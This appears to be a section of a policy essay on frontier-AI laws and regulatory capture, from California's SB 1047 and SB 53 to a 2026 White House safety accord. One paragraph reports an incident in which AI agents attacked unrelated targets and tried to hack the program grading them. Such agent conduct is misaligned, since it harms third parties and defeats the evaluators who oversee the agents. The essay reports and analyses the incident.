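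The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. The bill was much closer to what Altman had described to the Senate than anything Congress seriously considered.

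In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies for causing a catastrophe rather than for having an inadequate plan beforehand, and it opposed the bill's proposed agency. In August legislators removed the agency, dropped criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

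OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any specific provision. Google, Meta and several large investors also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported it.

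The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Both objections are reasonable, and critics of extinction talk could agree with the second. But if Newsom thought the bill was too narrow, he could have asked for a broader one.

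Some of the drafting complaints were also fair. Early versions of the bill worried open-source developers, who cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Legislators later limited the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that the bill would hurt university research. Newsom later appointed her as one of three leaders of a working group on frontier models. The group recommended that developers disclose more and that outsiders verify those disclosures.

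Wiener used the group's work for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, describe new models before releasing them, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It omits the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, duty of care and audits. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

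Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said that it would make official what leading developers already did. Such a law gives those developers a mild form of the advantage Salop and Scheffman describe, but SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep startups out. David Sacks's complaint that state regulation hurts startups therefore applies only weakly to SB 53.

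The history fits corrosive capture better. The companies with the most to lose opposed liability and mandatory audits, and the second law contains neither. Newsom had an interest in pleasing an industry that pays a lot of tax in California, but independent scientists had also given him conflicting advice. Whether the public lost depends on how well SB 1047 would have worked, which nobody can observe. Its mandatory audits might have produced mostly paperwork, because nobody had agreed on what auditors should check.

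### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments dropped the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a threshold based on training cost with one based on revenue. They also created an office to oversee developers and kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's.

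| Law | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: Parliament's draft to final law | Risk checks for all foundation models | Copyright and training-data disclosure | Stricter duties above a computing threshold |
| EU Code: second draft to final version | Mandatory check for illegal discrimination | Checks for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Instruction to consider other risks, including to rights |
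| California: SB 1047 to SB 53 | Shutdown ability, duty of care, audits | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Reports on new models, $500 million revenue threshold |
| New York: RAISE as passed to RAISE as amended | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, larger fines | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports | Oversight office, $500 million revenue threshold |

Illinois then adopted one of the duties California had dropped. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that operate nationally will have to comply. The return of this duty less than two years after the veto is evidence against any account in which companies steadily weaken the rules.

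The companies' other option was to have the federal government override state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that developers who voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to a defense bill failed later that year.

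In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as "banning state-level AI regulations", but a president cannot cancel a state law by order. California's law took effect in January 2026. By November 2026, New York had opened registration for the companies its law covers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

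Federal preemption without a strong national law would be the clearest case of corrosive capture in this history, because it would remove rules that legislatures had already passed. It has mostly failed so far, despite support from the president and some of the world's richest companies. Its supporters argue that state laws burden small companies. That argument is weak against laws that exempt small companies, but stronger against other state AI laws that don't.

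### Whether the warnings passed these laws or narrowed them

The warnings very probably helped to pass the American laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it includes cases in which a model escapes its developer's control. Legislators don't write such clauses unless they think the technology could become that dangerous. Wiener worked with people who had publicized the extinction statement, and he relied on their account of the danger.

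Ryan Calo predicted in 2023 that concern about human extinction would produce white papers and voluntary promises. In the United States, that concern also produced binding duties, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had tried to weaken or prevent. The duties are light, and much of what they require is disclosure, but a company that ignores its published safety plan can now be fined.

The warnings also determined what the laws cover. A developer whose model rejected thousands of qualified tenants because of their race would violate none of the main safety duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But SB 1047 never covered housing discrimination, so nobody had to remove that protection to pass the bill. Legislators also kept working on other harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, several about deepfakes, according to his office. In 2025 he signed a law on companion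 chatbots and vetoed a bill to limit the use of software to discipline or fire workers.

That second veto, the European delay and Colorado's decision in 2025 to postpone its own law against AI discrimination all spared many ordinary businesses that use AI. The frontier laws, by contrast, bind only a handful of developers, and a law with so few opponents, even rich ones, is easier to pass. This may explain the survival of the frontier laws better than any competition between future and present harms for legislators' attention.

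Europe is the better place to look for displacement, because its law began with present harms in 2021 and concern about extinction arrived halfway through. Kayser-Bril links the weakening of the AI Act to Ursula von der Leyen's 2023 speech about extinction, but the lobbying papers from that autumn support a different explanation, because they show companies and governments arguing about cost, copyright and European competitors. The Commission also proposed the Omnibus more than two years after the speech.

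*Byte by byte* also says that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and distracted from present harms. The documents it quotes show that companies had access, but not that talk of existential risk gave it to them. Google and Microsoft already met regularly with European officials, and the papers they gave those officials asked for fewer obligations without describing a catastrophe.

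The Code's treatment of discrimination remains the critics' strongest example. Google and Microsoft got a duty they disliked made optional without having to frighten anyone, because drafters who took extreme risks seriously had already separated those risks from the others.

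## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the White House accord

While legislators were drafting those laws, companies argued mostly about cost and competition. In September 2026, however, Dario Amodei cited the dangers of AI in asking the US government to let rival AI companies slow down together, which competition law might forbid. The heads of three rivals endorsed a slowdown within hours. Seventeen days later, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord that did not limit the pace of AI development.

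### A resignation and an essay

Some of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed.

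Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic at about the same time, writing that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who remained at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Members of Congress soon urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a pause.

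On Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

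The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.
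3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking whether anyone complies.

Amodei did not want to halt training. Even in hindsight, he saw little sense in the pause that others had called for in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behavior from the weak models of that time. He thought they could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be worth having. But he believed democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China without being overtaken by Chinese projects.

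The other executives endorsed the essay's proposals to different degrees. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, the only one of the three to promise any action, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said he would match the commitment on evaluators. That evening, Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. In an interview released the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

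Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and founded his own AI company a few months later. An endorsement without a commitment is therefore weak evidence of what he will do.

### Why rivals would need permission

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement.

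Suppose two companies each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months. If one waits a year between models, its customers leave for the other. If both agree to wait a year, each saves $5 billion annually and keeps its customers, who use older models for longer. The agreement might also give both companies' safety researchers the time they need. An outsider could not tell from its terms whether the people who signed it cared more about the commercial benefits or the safety research.

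Good intentions might not protect the companies in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. Competitors have also cooperated on a public problem in ways that made it worse. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop such controls, in a lawsuit that the carmakers settled.

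The narrow waiver Amodei wanted would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating a legal problem, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. The waiver would not oblige any company to slow down.

A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would give only partial protection, because states and private parties can also bring antitrust cases. Full protection would normally require an act of Congress, and it would not apply abroad. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and its only lenient guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

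In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They want safety talks, but with a structure that can serve "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

The suspicion has some merit, because much of what Amodei proposed needs no antitrust waiver. A company can admit evaluators on its own. Rivals can lobby Congress together for a safety law, and they can usually write technical standards together if they don't use them to fix prices or exclude competitors. The serious legal risk comes from agreeing to limit progress, and Congress could remove it by setting the limits itself, because the companies would then not need an agreement.

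That answer depends on Congress being willing to legislate. If it isn't, a waiver could still come with conditions, such as having a government official present, publishing minutes, banning discussion of prices and customers, and setting an expiry date. Amodei asked governments only for permission, so lawmakers would have had to add those conditions themselves.

### The refusal

David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, responded to the essay late on the night it appeared. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick.

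The dare is a harder test for the companies than it looks, because a company that believed its own warning but feared losing its customers would fail it, just as a bluffing company would. But it did identify something the companies could do without a waiver, and Anthropic had already done part of it by making its own commitment on evaluators.

Trump rejected the idea the next day while watching golf at his resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that negative forces were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that whoever won with AI would win. Stanciuc reports that Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction, on which the essay's argument rested, two days before it appeared.

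### The accord

On September 29 Trump and Johnson met technology executives at the White House. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to the Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump signed a two-page accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

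Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Models should not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
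- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They wrote that it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legal duties and names no auditors. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's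 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

| | Amodei's September proposal | The accord | AI Now's earlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator of each company's controls | Access on terms that regulators and researchers set |
| Pace | Common limits on unchecked progress | No limit | Speeding up or slowing down is too narrow a choice |
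| Legal force | Governments should require evaluators | Voluntary, with law as a later possibility | Enforceable law |
| Harms covered | Mainly loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems | Mainly present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance |

The accord would add little work for companies that already had safety programs. OpenAI's board had formed a safety committee in 2024. Several of the same companies had promised the Biden White House in 2023 that they would test their models internally and externally, and California's law already required published safety plans. For a company without a board committee or an outside auditor, the accord would mean more work. But an auditor who checks whether a company's controls operate as intended can approve controls that are designed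 to do too little. The AI Now Institute raised this objection to companies choosing their own safety thresholds.

The list of signatories also suggests that the accord required little of those who joined. Berkowitz does not list Zuckerberg or Huang among the executives who endorsed a slowdown. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, was a major donor to the election campaign for light regulation. The accord did not require a slowdown, so it was acceptable to people whether or not they had wanted one.

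*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Rivals could evidently agree in public to discuss safety without waiting for the waiver, so Hanley and Rao's suspicion looks stronger for talks about standards than for limits on pace, which the accord avoided.

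### Two months later

Trump had said that he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the accord, and that a committee of about ten people would watch over "the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies.

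The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they have no new legal penalty for it.

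The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The listed subjects do not include discrimination, surveillance or jobs. Critics would expect that omission from a process that began with warnings of catastrophe, but this administration had shown little wish to regulate those harms even before the warnings.

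In November the choice of auditors was still unsettled. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, asked in Fortune who audits the AI auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) writes of a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai would profit from a requirement to use accredited assessors, so the argument is a small example of a company asking for rules that suit it. But the problem is real, because companies that choose and pay their auditors can prefer lenient ones, and without a common standard readers can't tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

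Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, on terms the companies had negotiated. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), credited the accord with advocating "similar steps across the industry". That is generous, since an auditor who visits to check controls provides much less oversight than an embedded evaluator who can watch training. Amodei also outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He listed measures that Anthropic had taken voluntarily as first steps toward these principles.

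Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that would impose a pause and permanently ban superintelligence. It goes much further than Amodei's outline, which would let the companies continue at a slower pace. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

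### An attempt to keep competitors out

Several facts fit entry-barrier capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei's first essay promised that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wanted governments to make rivals adopt a practice that Anthropic had just adopted. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that a leading company will support this kind of rule.

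A slowdown among the leading companies keeps competitors out only if it also binds the companies behind them. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all waited a year, a smaller developer would have a year to catch up. The oil refiners in Stigler's example had the same problem, which is why they needed the government to restrict everyone else. A waiver alone would have given the AI companies something closer to a cartel, which newcomers could undercut.

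A legal speed limit on AI development would bind newcomers too, and its effect on them would depend on its design. Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's scores 80. If the law lets each company improve by 10% a year, the leader reaches 110 and the challenger 88, so the gap widens from 20 points to 22. If the law instead caps every company at 110 that year, the challenger may catch up. A leading company that wanted protection from competitors would favor the first rule, so its position on such details would be better evidence of its motives than its essays about the dangers of AI.

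The administration has so far given the companies no exemption, and the accord contains no license, quota or speed limit. Anthropic may have wanted an entry barrier, but it did not get one in 2026, and a failed attempt is not capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

### Self-regulation in place of law

The outcome looks more like corrosive capture. The companies signed a document that imposed no enforceable duty when members of Congress wanted to act, Sanders had a drastic proposal, and an election was five weeks away. Timnit Gebru had accused the companies of lobbying for this kind of self-policing. The day after the first essay, Berkowitz had suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "that's not on its terms".

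The episode also comes closer than any other American case in this history to Ryan Calo's prediction that fear of extinction would produce white papers, workshops and voluntary promises. Within three weeks of the accord, the government had commissioned a report and the companies had agreed to regular meetings and voluntary controls.

The cause of the weak response is less clear. Calo expected officials to accept the warning but do little about it, whereas Trump rejected it first. He had opposed new safety rules all along. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies may have strongly influenced that preference through lobbying and the argument about China, but Amodei's warning went against it.

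The accord also did not weaken existing safety law, since there was no general federal law and the state laws stayed in force. It would amount to corrosive capture if it stopped a law that would otherwise have passed. Evidence of that would be legislators dropping a bill and citing the accord as their reason. A federal measure that overrode state laws on the grounds that the accord had made them unnecessary would be even clearer evidence.

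### A warning that the government turned down

Finally, the executives may have meant what they said but been unable to get the government to act. The employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply suggest that many people inside the companies believed in the danger before Amodei asked for anything. Anthropic took the step it had promised. OpenAI postponed a share sale, citing safety, though it may have had other reasons. Amodei kept asking for binding law after the accord had given him an easy way to stop.

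Other behavior fits less easily. Anthropic went ahead with its own share offering in November, and Amodei wrote that month that "everything is happening faster". One of his reasons for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Both someone who believed the warning and someone who found it useful could act this way. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the outcome will be good if everyone does their job. Amodei's second essay says the risks can be "very small" with the right choices, but the questions of how small, and who should decide whether that is small enough, lead back to AI Now's objection about authority.

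The government did set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to and from China, which is part of the third step of Amodei's plan and which his second essay welcomes. Michael's reporting system also gives officials some of the information that embedded evaluators might produce. But the administration declined to require any slowdown, the measure that would have burdened the companies most.

Sincerity and corrosive capture can both be present here. Amodei may have believed what he said while Brockman and others preferred an accord to a law, and the president may not have needed any of them to persuade him. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. If it then proposes making the four layers mandatory, the companies' responses to the draft will show which of them wanted to be regulated.
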